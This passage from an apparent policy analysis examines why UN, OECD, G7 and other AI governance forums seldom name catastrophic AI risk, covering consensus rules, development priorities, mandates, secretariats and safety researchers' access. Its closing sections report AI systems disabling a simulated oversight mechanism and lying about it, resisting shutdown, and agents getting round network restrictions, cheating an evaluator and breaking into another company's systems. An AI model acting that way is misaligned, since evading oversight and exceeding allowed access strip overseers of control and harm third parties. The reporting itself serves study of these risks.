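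Many international bodies decide by consensus even though their rules allow a vote. In a database of international environmental regimes that Hovi and Sprinz cite, unanimity or consensus made up 47 percent of the formal decision rules but 79 percent of the rules that members used in practice. The effect of holding a vote instead depends on what the majority wants.

### "First and foremost, a development issue"

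Many governments rank access to AI, the capacity to use it and the harms it already does above the risks of models they do not build. The arithmetic above does not describe them, because it is based on most members wanting to mention catastrophic risk and a few resisting. If a text that reflects their ranking leaves out catastrophic risk, it is because these governments asked for other things, not because they failed to get a warning adopted.

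Their argument came up in July 2026 at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, used almost the same words in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

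Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science minister, said in a session recorded in the United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3* (2026) that institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. She added that the United States held roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15 percent. Other governments can sign a warning about the most capable models, but they have little say over how companies train them and often have no means of testing them.

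It can do more about electricity, broadband, skills and public services. The Group of 77 argued that AI could improve health systems, schools and harvests, but only in countries with the infrastructure, money and trained people to use it. It expected countries to be divided by their capacity to shape the technology as well as by their access to it. It wanted permanent programmes to build that capacity, voluntary funding for them, and a Dialogue that led to practical projects. The South Centre also wanted open-source AI, technology transfer and control over national data.

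Being left out is also a harm, and one that has already begun. Pakistan's technology minister said in the closing plenary that the benefits would gather where capability already was. Job losses, biased systems, the extraction of data and new forms of dependence would fall on those least able to absorb them. The speech is in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* (2026), along with many others that made related points:

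- Indonesia's minister summed up the country's position as "capacity before compliance". A state without trained regulators or testing facilities cannot apply demanding rules, however sensible they are.
- Rwanda's minister said that a handful of wealthy countries had over half of the world's data centres, and that African firms struggled to grow when every market had its own rulebook.
- Côte d'Ivoire's minister said that AI must not be a privilege for some economies and platforms.
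- Zimbabwe's minister backed the Secretary-General's proposal for a global fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power.
- Chile's minister wanted governance "not born out of fear but out of knowledge".
- The minister from the Maldives proposed to judge AI governance by whether a government on a small and distant island could use these tools safely for its people.

These speeches are better evidence of governments' priorities than a joint declaration, because no partner could veto a sentence in them. If these governments had wanted to warn of catastrophe but could not get the warning into UN texts, they could easily have given it in Geneva. Most talked about computing power and skills instead, which suggests a real difference in priorities.

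The plenary's theme, harnessing the benefits of AI for all, did push speakers in that direction, and each had only a few minutes. A more serious problem for the argument is that richer governments also said little about catastrophe, so the development agenda of poorer states was not the only reason the speeches left it out. The American representative talked about adoption, protecting children, preventing censorship and voluntary cooperation with industry. The European Commission's speaker said that frontier AI had reached capabilities nobody had imagined a few weeks before, then warned about the manipulation of children and criminal attacks on power grids. Germany came closer, calling for AI that does not allow "dangerous misuse" and remains a tool in human hands.

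Governments outside the rich democracies also differ in their views on AI. Iraq's minister wanted AI kept well away from lethal weapons. Bahrain was leading exploratory work towards a study of a global treaty on AI, with cooperation on AI-related risks as one of its aims. Thailand's minister asked whether countries could embrace AI "while remaining in control", but went on to name fragmented rules as the greatest risk to trust.

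A development agenda can include safety, even if it doesn't start there. A critic might object that an AI-designed pathogen would spread to countries that have never trained a model. Defenders of the agenda can reasonably reply that developing countries' governments need laboratories, evaluators and a place in the standards bodies before they can respond to such a threat, and that these are among the things they are asking for. The South Centre explicitly wanted developing countries to take part in setting safety approaches and evaluation frameworks.

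It is harder to say where the priorities come from. Bogantes Zamora cited an estimate that 118 countries, mainly in the global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions of AI governance. The Geneva speeches are evidence that many governments have other priorities, but not that those priorities would stay the same if the governments had more exposure to the subject.

### Entry rules and what institutions value

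If membership determines what forums cover, forums with different entry rules should produce different texts. Guey and colleagues come closest to testing this, because they also coded their fifteen cases by how each admits members. "Values-gated" bodies admit states that share certain commitments, such as democracy and human rights, while "universal-open" bodies admit any state. The remaining cases are regional bodies, clubs, and the OECD's principles, the only case they classed as gated by capability.

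The table below averages their index, on which rights and safety count as negative, by entry rule and adds the coverage scores for words.

| Entry rule | Cases coded | Average orientation | Coverage score for words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values-gated | GPAI, network of safety institutes, G7, Council of Europe | −1.25 | 1, 1, 3, 1 |
| Capability-gated | OECD | −1.0 | 1 |
| Regional | African Union, ASEAN, EU AI Act | −0.17 | 1, 1, not scored |
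| Club | Bletchley, Seoul, BRICS | +0.17 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Universal-open | UN Dialogue and Panel, UNESCO, China's 2023 initiative, China's proposed organisation | +1.125 | 1, 1, not scored, not scored |

The gap between −1.25 and +1.125 is large on an index that runs from −2 to +3. Guey and colleagues also found a sharp difference over development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies put it at the centre of its agenda, while six of the other seven did, with ASEAN's guide in between. They see a trade-off in which screening for shared values makes a body more cohesive but smaller, while open membership brings breadth but thinner commitments.

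That would fit the membership explanation well, but the index counts rights and safety together, so a low score may reflect worry about discrimination in hiring rather than about loss of control.

The average for the four universal bodies is also fragile. China proposed two of them, and Guey and colleagues coded one of those from a founding statement because it was not yet operating. Without the two Chinese cases, the average drops from +1.125 to +0.5. Openness also counts towards the index, and the group is defined by open entry, so part of the gap may come from this overlap.

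The last column of the table shows that every score of 3 belongs to a forum that restricts entry. But seven of the ten restricted bodies with a score got only 1, including GPAI and the Council of Europe, which select for the same democratic values as the G7. Shared values may help governments agree on a warning, but they clearly aren't enough to produce one.

The evidence that open membership prevents a warning is also thin, because only two universal bodies have a score. If entry rules made no difference and the three high scores fell at random among the twelve scored bodies, there would be a 55 percent chance that neither universal body got one. The pattern is consistent with the membership explanation, but it would not be surprising even if that explanation were false.

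### When the General Assembly votes

Unlike forums that require consensus, the General Assembly can decide by vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, and important ones, such as approving the budget, need two-thirds. If each of 193 states independently had a 60 percent chance of backing a proposal, it would win a simple majority more than 99 percent of the time.

The Assembly created both the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue by consensus, through resolution 79/325 of August 2025. When it had to appoint the Panel's 40 members less than six months later, the United States asked for a recorded vote. 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 of the 193 members recorded no position. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according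 to The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

The American objection would have stopped the appointments under a strict unanimity rule, but under majority rule the United States lost by a wide margin. The episode also shows that consensus can be poor evidence of members' support. The United States let the resolution through without a vote in August, but by February it was registering a "strong objection" to the Panel as constituted and calling both the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate.

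Ukraine abstained for a reason unrelated to either complaint. Its delegate supported the Panel but objected to an expert Russia had nominated, citing possible conflicts of interest. Vote tallies can therefore mislead, since states may cast the same vote for very different reasons.

Several governments regretted that a vote was held at all, including Mexico and Uruguay, which spoke for the Group of 77 and China. Yet the Assembly votes routinely. In its previous session, at a meeting where delegates also discussed the Panel and the Dialogue, it voted 114 to 1 on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, with only the United States against. Members seem to treat AI as a subject on which they ought to agree, and they hold back from voting on it by choice.

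More voting would not necessarily produce stronger warnings. Majority rule shifts power from the most reluctant member to those in the middle, who in the Assembly are mostly developing countries. After the vote on the Panel, China's delegate urged it to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and Iran's said the Panel must hear the voice of developing countries. If the Assembly voted now on its priorities for AI, development would probably win easily.

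Consensus and members' priorities are therefore competing explanations for the Assembly's bland texts. Voting would remove the main obstacle if that obstacle were consensus, but it might push catastrophic risk even further down the list if most members would rather talk about something else. The February vote isn't a direct test, because it was about forty names and not about a sentence on catastrophe. Together with the Geneva speeches, though, it makes the explanation based on members' priorities look more likely.

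### The Geneva dialogue and its summary

UN officials were clearly aware of catastrophic AI risk when the Global Dialogue brought delegations from 163 countries to Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. On the eve of the meeting, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), a UN News report republished by Global Issues, described the event's central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing such harm. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reported that the Secretary-General, António Guterres, opened with four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency.

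Safety had its own session on the second day, but the session's full title was "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI: interoperability and compatibility of approaches". Interoperability here means that countries with different laws can still compare evidence and recognise one another's safeguards. The facilitator, from the UN's intellectual property agency, compared it to travel adapters, which let a laptop work abroad even though countries use different plugs.

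Bogantes Zamora, who co-led the session, proposed a modest start before the 2027 meeting: shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, incident reports that other countries can use, and tests in more languages. Rebecca Finlay, the other co-lead and head of the non-profit Partnership on AI, called for precautionary action on "the most severe risks", but mentioned protecting children and other vulnerable groups in the same sentence. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, warned that AI agents that can act in many steps could outpace the practices meant to govern them.

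Interoperability suits a universal forum because governments can work on it without agreeing which dangers are the most serious. Its limits also came up at the session. A speaker from the technology company Infosys described an attempt to match rules automatically across jurisdictions. In an international standard, "transparency" meant that a model should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant keeping logs and other evidence. Two governments could therefore sign the same sentence on transparency and take on different duties.

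Japan's representative reported that a comparison of the G7's Hiroshima framework with ASEAN's had found many more common points than gaps, and that social or cultural differences could explain most of the gaps. Such a comparison naturally favours what both sides already accept. The Hiroshima code includes the risk of models copying themselves, but the risks listed in ASEAN's published guides do not, so a common version could easily omit it.

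The co-chairs of the Geneva meeting, from El Salvador and Estonia, issued an 18-page summary on 8 September, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026). Members did not negotiate a declaration, and the summary is a chair's statement, so it doesn't change the Assembly's score for words. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) lists four areas where the co-chairs saw members converging: AI's promise for development if countries weigh the opportunities against the risks, the need to close gaps in capacity, the protection of human rights and especially of children, and the need for cooperation. None of the four mentions catastrophic harm or loss of control.

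The consensus rule can't fully explain this, because the co-chairs did not need every member to approve their words. They might still have kept to what they thought nobody would dispute. Yet they listed human rights, and *Dialogue as Governance*, a 2026 analysis by legal scholars on EJIL: Talk!, notes that the Group of 77's statement doesn't contain the phrase. It concludes that human rights divide the members and that access to technology was the only theme with a real chance of producing commitments. The co-chairs evidently had some freedom to go beyond what every bloc had said. Human rights did have an advantage over catastrophic AI risk, because drafters can repeat wording from the many earlier texts in which UN members endorsed them, while there is no comparable stock of agreed UN language on catastrophic AI risk.

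In September, Bogantes Zamora and Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, called for independent tests of new AI systems against agreed thresholds before release, and for a common UN baseline on safety. They would build the baseline partly from the G7's Hiroshima code and the commitments that companies made at the Seoul summit. If UN members agreed, the UN could adopt wording from these smaller forums by reference, without renegotiating every line. The proposal came partly from a minister of a developing country, which shows that some supporters of the development agenda also support work on frontier safety.

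Governments that want to discuss frontier AI don't have to wait for the UN. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government published on Government.nl on 10 November, calls the risks of frontier models "inherently global". Another venue can make silence at the UN matter less to the states that care most about these risks, but it doesn't guarantee an agreed text. Even the G7, with only seven members, issued a chair's statement rather than an agreed text in October 2026.

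The next Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, back to back with a UN forum on science and technology for development, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation expects the new co-chairs to work towards common understandings among the members. These would be harder to produce than a summary because governments would have to agree to them. The co-chairs are from Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea, which co-hosted the Seoul summit. The membership will be the same as in Geneva. If members adopt a text in New York that names severe harm, that would show that universal membership does not always prevent a forum from doing so. If they settle on capacity and child protection again, the drafts and national statements should show whether anyone asked for more.

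## Mandates and secretariats

Consensus rules and members' priorities affect what governments agree on, but many subjects never reach negotiation. Governments send telecommunications officials to a telecommunications body and lawyers to a human rights body, and each body's permanent staff prepare papers on what they know. A delegate who raised engineered pathogens at either one would probably hear that another organisation deals with them. The final text would then omit the subject without anyone having to block it.

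Unlike consensus alone, this explanation accounts for why several of the bodies that scored 1 for words described particular harms rather than using the same vague sentence about risk. The harms match each body's founding purpose, such as threats to rights and democracy at the Council of Europe.

### How staff define a problem

*Rules for the World* (2004), by the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore, treats international organisations as bureaucracies with authority of their own, whereas most earlier theories treated them as tools that states use. States write the mission statements, but these are usually ambiguous, and staff have to turn them into procedures. In doing so, they often decide "if there is a problem at all, what kind of problem it is" and who should solve it. The World Bank, for instance, defines what counts as poverty and which data measure it, and governments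 then argue about policy in those terms.

Secretariat staff can influence how a forum handles AI in several practical ways. They choose the consultants and experts who advise a committee. They write first drafts, and delegates then spend most of their time on that text. They design reporting forms, so companies and governments describe their own work using the staff's categories. Between meetings, when ministers have turned to other matters, staff hold workshops and publish updates, which makes it easier to put the subject on the next agenda.

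Barnett and Finnemore describe how economists at the International Monetary Fund made ever deeper intervention in national economies seem logical, although states had barred it in the Fund's founding articles. They also describe how peacekeeping staff at the UN Secretariat came to value impartiality so highly that ignoring crimes against humanity in Rwanda seemed legitimate to them, although the catastrophe was plainly UN business. Their theory therefore supports explanations based on staff more than those based on founding terms. A forum may be silent on catastrophic AI risk because of what its staff are used to doing, even if its mandate allows it to address the subject.

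Staff influence also has limits. Barnett and Finnemore accept that states often provide the money, usually dominate the top decision-making bodies and choose the chief executive. Staff probably have most influence where member states have no strong view.

### Four mandates, four kinds of risk

The OECD's founding convention of 1960 commits it to promoting economic growth, employment and trade. When its governments adopted their AI principles in 2019, they wrote that AI was "transforming societies, economic sectors and the world of work" (quoted in Natorski). The staff who work on AI belong to a directorate for science, technology and innovation. Its director, Jerry Sheehan, described transparency about risk as a way of building trust and "accelerating" the adoption of AI (OECD, 2025). In this view, dangerous systems are a problem partly because they discourage people from using safe ones.

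The OECD also tracks AI incidents through press reports, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* identifies patterns in synthetic media, privacy, cyberattacks and health. Press reports are a sensible way to follow deepfakes, but journalists hear little about near misses inside laboratories, and counting incidents gives little warning of an unprecedented catastrophe.

The choice of advisers has a similar effect. For its guidance on responsible AI, the OECD (2026) drew on an expert group of more than 100 people from government, civil society, workers' organisations and companies. Trade union committees, business committees and civil society networks then reviewed the text. An economic organisation would naturally consult these people about corporate conduct, whereas a body concerned with epidemics would have started with different advisers.

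The Council of Europe has the tightest legal limits of the four. Its 1949 statute excludes national defence from its scope, and Article 3 of its AI convention repeats the exclusion. Under the same article, states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The article also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention therefore does not cover military AI, and it would cover a model that escaped control in a laboratory only if testing could cause such interference.

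The lawyers who service the convention work in a directorate for human rights and the rule of law. States must assess AI systems by their effects on those two areas and on democracy, so they treat AI risk as harm to somebody's rights. That approach suits a person whom an algorithm has wrongly refused benefits, because a court can order a remedy, but it offers much less after a pandemic.

A human rights mandate can cover mass death. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights, which is part of the Council of Europe, found that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to protect residents near an Istanbul rubbish tip from a known danger. A methane explosion at the tip had killed 39 people. Drafters who wanted to mention AI-assisted weapons or loss of control could have used the same reasoning.

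UNESCO's 1945 constitution gives it the task of promoting peace through education, science and culture. Its Director-General appointed 24 experts in 2020 to write the first draft of the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, and UNESCO staff now help governments assess how ready they are to apply it. The recommendation's long-term concern is that AI could challenge people's sense of their own experience, agency and dignity. Someone worried about loss of control might consider the same increasingly capable machines and ask whether anyone could switch them off.

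The ITU's constitution concerns telecommunications, and its staff support the engineers and officials who write technical standards. The ITU therefore treats AI risk as a question of whether systems are reliable, secure and able to work together.

The ITU's staff know about the gravest risks, though. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) covers the promise by sixteen developers at the Seoul summit to publish "severe-risk" frameworks, and a civil society finding that only six had fully met their commitments. It also describes unofficial talks in which American and Chinese experts used simulations to work through sensitive scenarios. The report doesn't raise the ITU's score, because the ITU's members did not adopt it. But ignorance in the secretariat can't explain why members' own texts keep to standards and trustworthy AI.

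Timing may explain part of the difference between these bodies and the summits. Scholefield and colleagues describe an unprecedented wave of policy after the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. The OECD's principles and UNESCO's recommendation were adopted before then, when fewer governments were discussing frontier AI. This explanation is weaker for the OECD, because its members revised their principles in May 2024, the month of the Seoul summit, and still did not mention severe harm.

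### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The strongest evidence for secretariat influence is the scheme for companies to report how they apply the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The G7 has no permanent secretariat, so in 2024 its members asked the OECD to develop a way to monitor the code. According to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process reporting* (2024), a G7 working group oversaw the drafting, while the OECD supported the work, presented the first draft and ran a pilot with 20 organisations from ten countries. Half of the countries, including Israel and Switzerland, were not G7 members.

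Voluntary reporting began in February 2025. Organisations describe how they identify risks, test and secure their models, handle incidents, label AI-generated content and invest in safety research, and the OECD publishes their answers.

The first questionnaire based on the code, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, leaves out the code's gravest risks. It has general questions about cybersecurity but none on weapons risks, offensive cyber capabilities or self-copying models. A company could therefore complete it without considering whether its model might help somebody make a weapon.

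The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, which replaced it in May 2026, brought much of this back.

| Subject | First version, 2025 | Version 2.0, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of risk | How the organisation defines risks, "such as unreasonable risks" | Adds an option for safeguards tied to dangerous capabilities, such as weapons, cyberattacks and "dangerous advanced autonomy" |
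| Severe risk | No separate question | How the organisation sets thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable" |
| Wider harm to society | How it works with others on "systemic risks" | How it works with others on risks with "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts" |
| AI agents | No question | Limits on what agents can do, human power to interrupt them, monitoring and logs |
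| Outside testing | Whether it uses independent experts | Adds whether national AI safety institutes take part |
| Form of answer | Mostly free text | Set options combined with free text |

The OECD's questions on severe risk refer companies to the commitments that developers made in Seoul. Those commitments predate the first questionnaire, so a lack of suitable language does not explain why it omitted severe risk. Version 2.0 also covers newer commitments from New Delhi on testing models in more languages and publishing statistics about their use. Three months after governments endorsed a summit declaration that did not contain the word "risk", OECD staff were asking companies about the subjects of both summits in one form.

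The preset answers matter for the reason Barnett and Finnemore give. When companies answered in free text, each chose which dangers to discuss. Now an employee of a small software firm will see thresholds for weapons capabilities listed among normal safety practices. The same revision also kept the OECD's economic perspective, changing "systemic risks" to socio-economic risks.

It is harder to tell how much of this the staff initiated. The OECD tested the revision with organisations from seven countries and took advice from individual experts. The OECD's *G7 reporting framework* acknowledges that leading AI developers helped write the first version. The staff may have pressed for the new questions or simply written down what the largest companies were already doing. The G7's digital ministers praised the revision in May 2026, so the staff were not working against their members' wishes. The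 staff clearly kept the work going, and the OECD co-hosted a session on the framework in New Delhi during the week of the AI Impact Summit, according to its *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*.

Participation has grown steadily. In April 2025, the OECD published reports from 19 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI (OECD, *A milestone in international AI transparency*). The total had reached 25 by February 2026 (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *広島AIプロセス等の国際・国内動向報告*, 2026). By October, 31 organisations had answered version 2.0 (Akinai, *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢*, 2026). Seven were Japanese companies, the same number as in the first round.

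However, the number of participants is a poor guide to how well the reporting covers catastrophic risk. More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, and the OECD (2026) list includes a preparatory school, the Paris transport operator and an online fashion retailer. The OECD designed version 2.0 to attract smaller firms in particular. Only a handful of companies build models that could plausibly help someone make a biological weapon, so one missing frontier developer would matter more than a dozen new participants. The OECD's 2025 review of the first reports found that larger technology firms generally had more advanced ways of assessing systemic and society-wide risks.

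The questionnaire does not count towards the OECD's score for words because the OECD's members did not adopt it as their own statement. If it did count, version 2.0 of it would score at least 2. The OECD's staff have therefore asked companies about graver dangers than its member governments have named in their principles.

### The safety institutes after the change of name

The members of the network of AI safety institutes changed its public language while the same offices carried on. At its launch in San Francisco in November 2024, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" and help governments understand the risks of advanced systems. A year later, in San Diego, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as MLex reported in *International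 Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to long-term priorities and the pace of AI. It discussed trust, adoption and jobs, and it referred to measuring the capabilities of advanced AI, whereas the founding statement had referred to its risks. Britain also became coordinator.

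By February 2026 the network's members had agreed on principles for testing, according to *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Under these principles, evaluators should say what a test is for, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat them, check the results and state the uncertainty. In July the network completed its first guidance document, for independent evaluators, and met in Seoul. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) still lists the ten founding members, including the United States, and names AI agents as the next topic.

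Whether this guidance is still work on catastrophic risk depends on how the institutes use it. It covers how to choose benchmarks, compare results and draw out a model's best performance. An evaluator could use it to test a model's ability to help with nerve agents or to do school mathematics. Canada's institute, writing on what evaluators should disclose, argued for withholding sensitive chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber datasets, so the members still discuss the dangerous cases.

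In February, the members left open whether evaluations should use "risk models", which explain how a measured ability could lead to real harm. Risk models matter because, as Scholefield and colleagues discuss, an AI model that answers questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Without a risk model, a government may measure an ability very well and still not know whether to worry about it.

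The network is also an imperfect test of Barnett and Finnemore's theory, because its staff work for national governments. Ministers can redirect or close an institute much more easily than a treaty organisation. The new name may have helped the technical staff continue their work by making the network easier to support for governments that disliked talk of safety. Just as possibly, those governments wanted better measurement all along. Either way, the staff kept their methods and contacts, while the link to catastrophe became less explicit.

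### Coverage or only framing?

None of the three forums that named loss of control had a founding treaty or a permanent secretariat. Nobody could rule the subject out of order by pointing to a charter, which fits part of the explanation. But national civil servants got catastrophic risk into the texts without permanent forum staff, which fits badly with the idea that such staff are necessary.

Having the authority to discuss catastrophic AI risk does not ensure that a forum will do so, either. The UN Charter allows the General Assembly to discuss practically any question, including peace and security, but the Assembly named no severe harm in its resolutions of March and July 2024 and limited both to non-military AI. Forums with similar mandates also treat AI differently. The OECD and APEC both deal with economic policy, but the OECD had AI principles four years before APEC's leaders published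 a declaration that did not mention AI.

Member states have expanded the work of organisations with narrow economic, cultural or human rights mandates to cover disasters that can kill thousands of people. The OECD houses the Nuclear Energy Agency, which works on reactor safety. UNESCO's oceanographic commission has coordinated tsunami warnings in the Pacific since the 1960s, and the Council of Europe has had an agreement on major natural and technological disasters since 1987. Members could do the same for AI, at least outside the military field, if enough of them agreed.

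Of the two Hiroshima questionnaires, only the 2026 version has questions on severe risk. The OECD's mandate and the code of conduct were the same in 2025 and 2026, so something other than the mandate must have changed.

Mandates therefore seem to affect how a forum frames AI risk more than whether its members can take up catastrophic risks. A defender of this explanation can reply that framing matters because it affects which ministries attend and what they can do afterwards. If a forum frames a risk wrongly, the people who could act on it may be absent. Telecommunications officials, for example, can agree on a standard, but they cannot usually commit a health ministry to monitor laboratories. Lawyers can write a right of complaint into a treaty, but they have no power over how a model's files are secured.

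G7 ministers faced this problem in October 2026, when they discussed the security of frontier AI. Akinai reports that the chair's statement lists four existing G7 channels, which deal with digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs. The finance channel brings in cyber experts from finance ministries and central banks. Ministers considered a high-level group to coordinate the channels if a serious development involved several of them, but did not decide to create one.

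Framing also affected which countries took part. The same online meeting also covered protecting young people online, and France, as chair, invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea for that item alone. Only the G7's members and the OECD discussed frontier AI. This left out South Korea, which had co-hosted the Seoul summit two years earlier, and Kenya. Both countries belong to the network whose work the chair's statement recommended using.

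## Access of AI safety researchers

AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing severe harm or escaping human control, may be the reason some forums took up catastrophic risk. They have had unusually good access to governments since 2023. Writing the questions that the OECD added to its Hiroshima questionnaire in 2026, for example, required knowledge of severe risk.

Few diplomats would think of a model hiding its abilities from its testers unless a specialist told them about it. This danger has a chance of getting into a forum's text if specialists reach the drafters, but otherwise it will probably be left out even if nobody opposes including it.

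### When governments listen to experts

In 1992 the American political scientist Peter Haas described when epistemic communities change what governments do together. These are networks of recognised experts who share a policy aim and causal beliefs about a problem. Their influence depends on three conditions. Leaders must be uncertain which policy serves their interests. The experts must agree on what causes the problem, so that officials in different capitals hear the same account. The experts also need a channel to decision-makers, preferably posts inside ministries or international bodies.

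In the same journal issue, Emanuel Adler described a case where all this happened. American arms control specialists worked out ideas about stable deterrence, took them into government and passed them to Soviet counterparts. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences.

AI met the first condition after the launch of ChatGPT, but the second is harder to meet. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. AI scientists as a whole are therefore not an epistemic community on this subject. Safety researchers are closer to one, but they compete with researchers who have their own shared beliefs about discrimination, labour and corporate power. When governments could listen to either group, a lot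 depends on which one has access to them.

Charli Carpenter's book *"Lost" Causes* (2014) helps to explain who gets access to international forums. The book found that campaigners depend on a few well-connected organisations, such as Human Rights Watch, to adopt their cause. These gatekeepers consider how a cause fits their existing work and relationships as well as how much harm is at stake. A small group of academics had campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2009, but a large coalition formed only after Human Rights Watch took up the issue in 2012.

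Philosophers and programmers had warned for years about extinction from AI, with little effect on diplomacy. In May 2023, several hundred researchers signed a one-sentence statement calling it "a global priority" to reduce that risk. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known computer scientists in the world. A year later, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which governments had commissioned, cited the statement but noted that it did not explicitly mention loss of control.

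Bengio already had access to international forums in 2020, when he co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI, about three years before he made loss of control his main public concern. Including an eminent scientist was evidently not enough to get a forum to take up catastrophic risk; the scientist also had to believe in the danger.

### Inside the British government in 2023

In March 2023 the British government published a white paper on AI regulation that mentioned existential risk only in passing. Eight months later it hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where it persuaded 27 other countries and the EU to warn of catastrophic harm.

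Safety researchers and their allies joined the British government in the months before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023. In April the technology investor Ian Hogarth argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". In June the government made him chair of a new taskforce on frontier models. The taskforce's advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities. In October the government published a discussion paper for the summit that included a section on losing control of AI.

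This is the closest match to Haas's third condition, because the researchers were advising the host while it prepared the text. But the advisory board also included the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met the heads of three frontier developers in May. Without the drafts, it is impossible to say which of these people put "issues of control" into the declaration.

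### The International AI Safety Report

The Bletchley summit gave the researchers a more permanent channel. The British government, with the support of the other participants, commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI and appointed Bengio to chair it. Britain set the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control (Pouget, Dennis et al., *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*, 2024). Experts from 30 countries, the EU and the UN could comment and dissent. The Irish representative dissented, objecting that the tone was "excessively negative".

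The 2025 edition defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". It called such scenarios hypothetical, though some experts thought they could be as severe as human extinction. For this to happen, an AI system would need abilities well beyond those of systems at the time and would have to use them against its overseers, either by design or because of a technical fault.

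Bengio and colleagues kept the definition in 2026 and examined a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against people's intentions, and the environment in which people deploy it. The environment matters because a customer service chatbot has far fewer ways to cause harm than an agent with access to cloud computing. In one laboratory study, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. Bengio and colleagues still concluded that current systems could not pose loss-of-control risks, partly because AI agents failed on longer tasks. But the length of tasks that agents could finish had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Bengio and colleagues' evidence ended in December 2025, before the incidents of 2026.

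Governments received the report at successive summits. Bengio's team presented an interim version in Seoul in May 2024, published the first full edition shortly before the Paris summit in February 2025, and showcased the second in New Delhi a year later. Bengio also drew on it in a briefing to the Security Council.

### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly gave its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI a broad subject. According to the panel's *FAQ*, it must produce an annual report but can also write briefs on any issue of concern "as it deems necessary". Its findings do not need UN approval. Governments have far more control over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where they approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

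Researchers had asked for something like this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) recommended that the panel's working groups be able to publish "special ad hoc reports" on timely topics. Others may have proposed the same, so UN members didn't necessarily take the idea from Oxford. Part of the Panel's freedom also comes from its vague founding resolution, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* attributes to governments' failure to agree on detailed operating principles.

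More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, with no more than two from any country, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American objections. In March the members elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, the panel found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and reported that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

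The first thematic brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed on 21 September. It examined an incident in which AI agents under training and evaluation at OpenAI got round network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human had directed the individual steps. In the Panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions had come together: "a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it". According to the Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the brief reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments could adapt. It gives no probability for severe loss of control and makes no recommendations.

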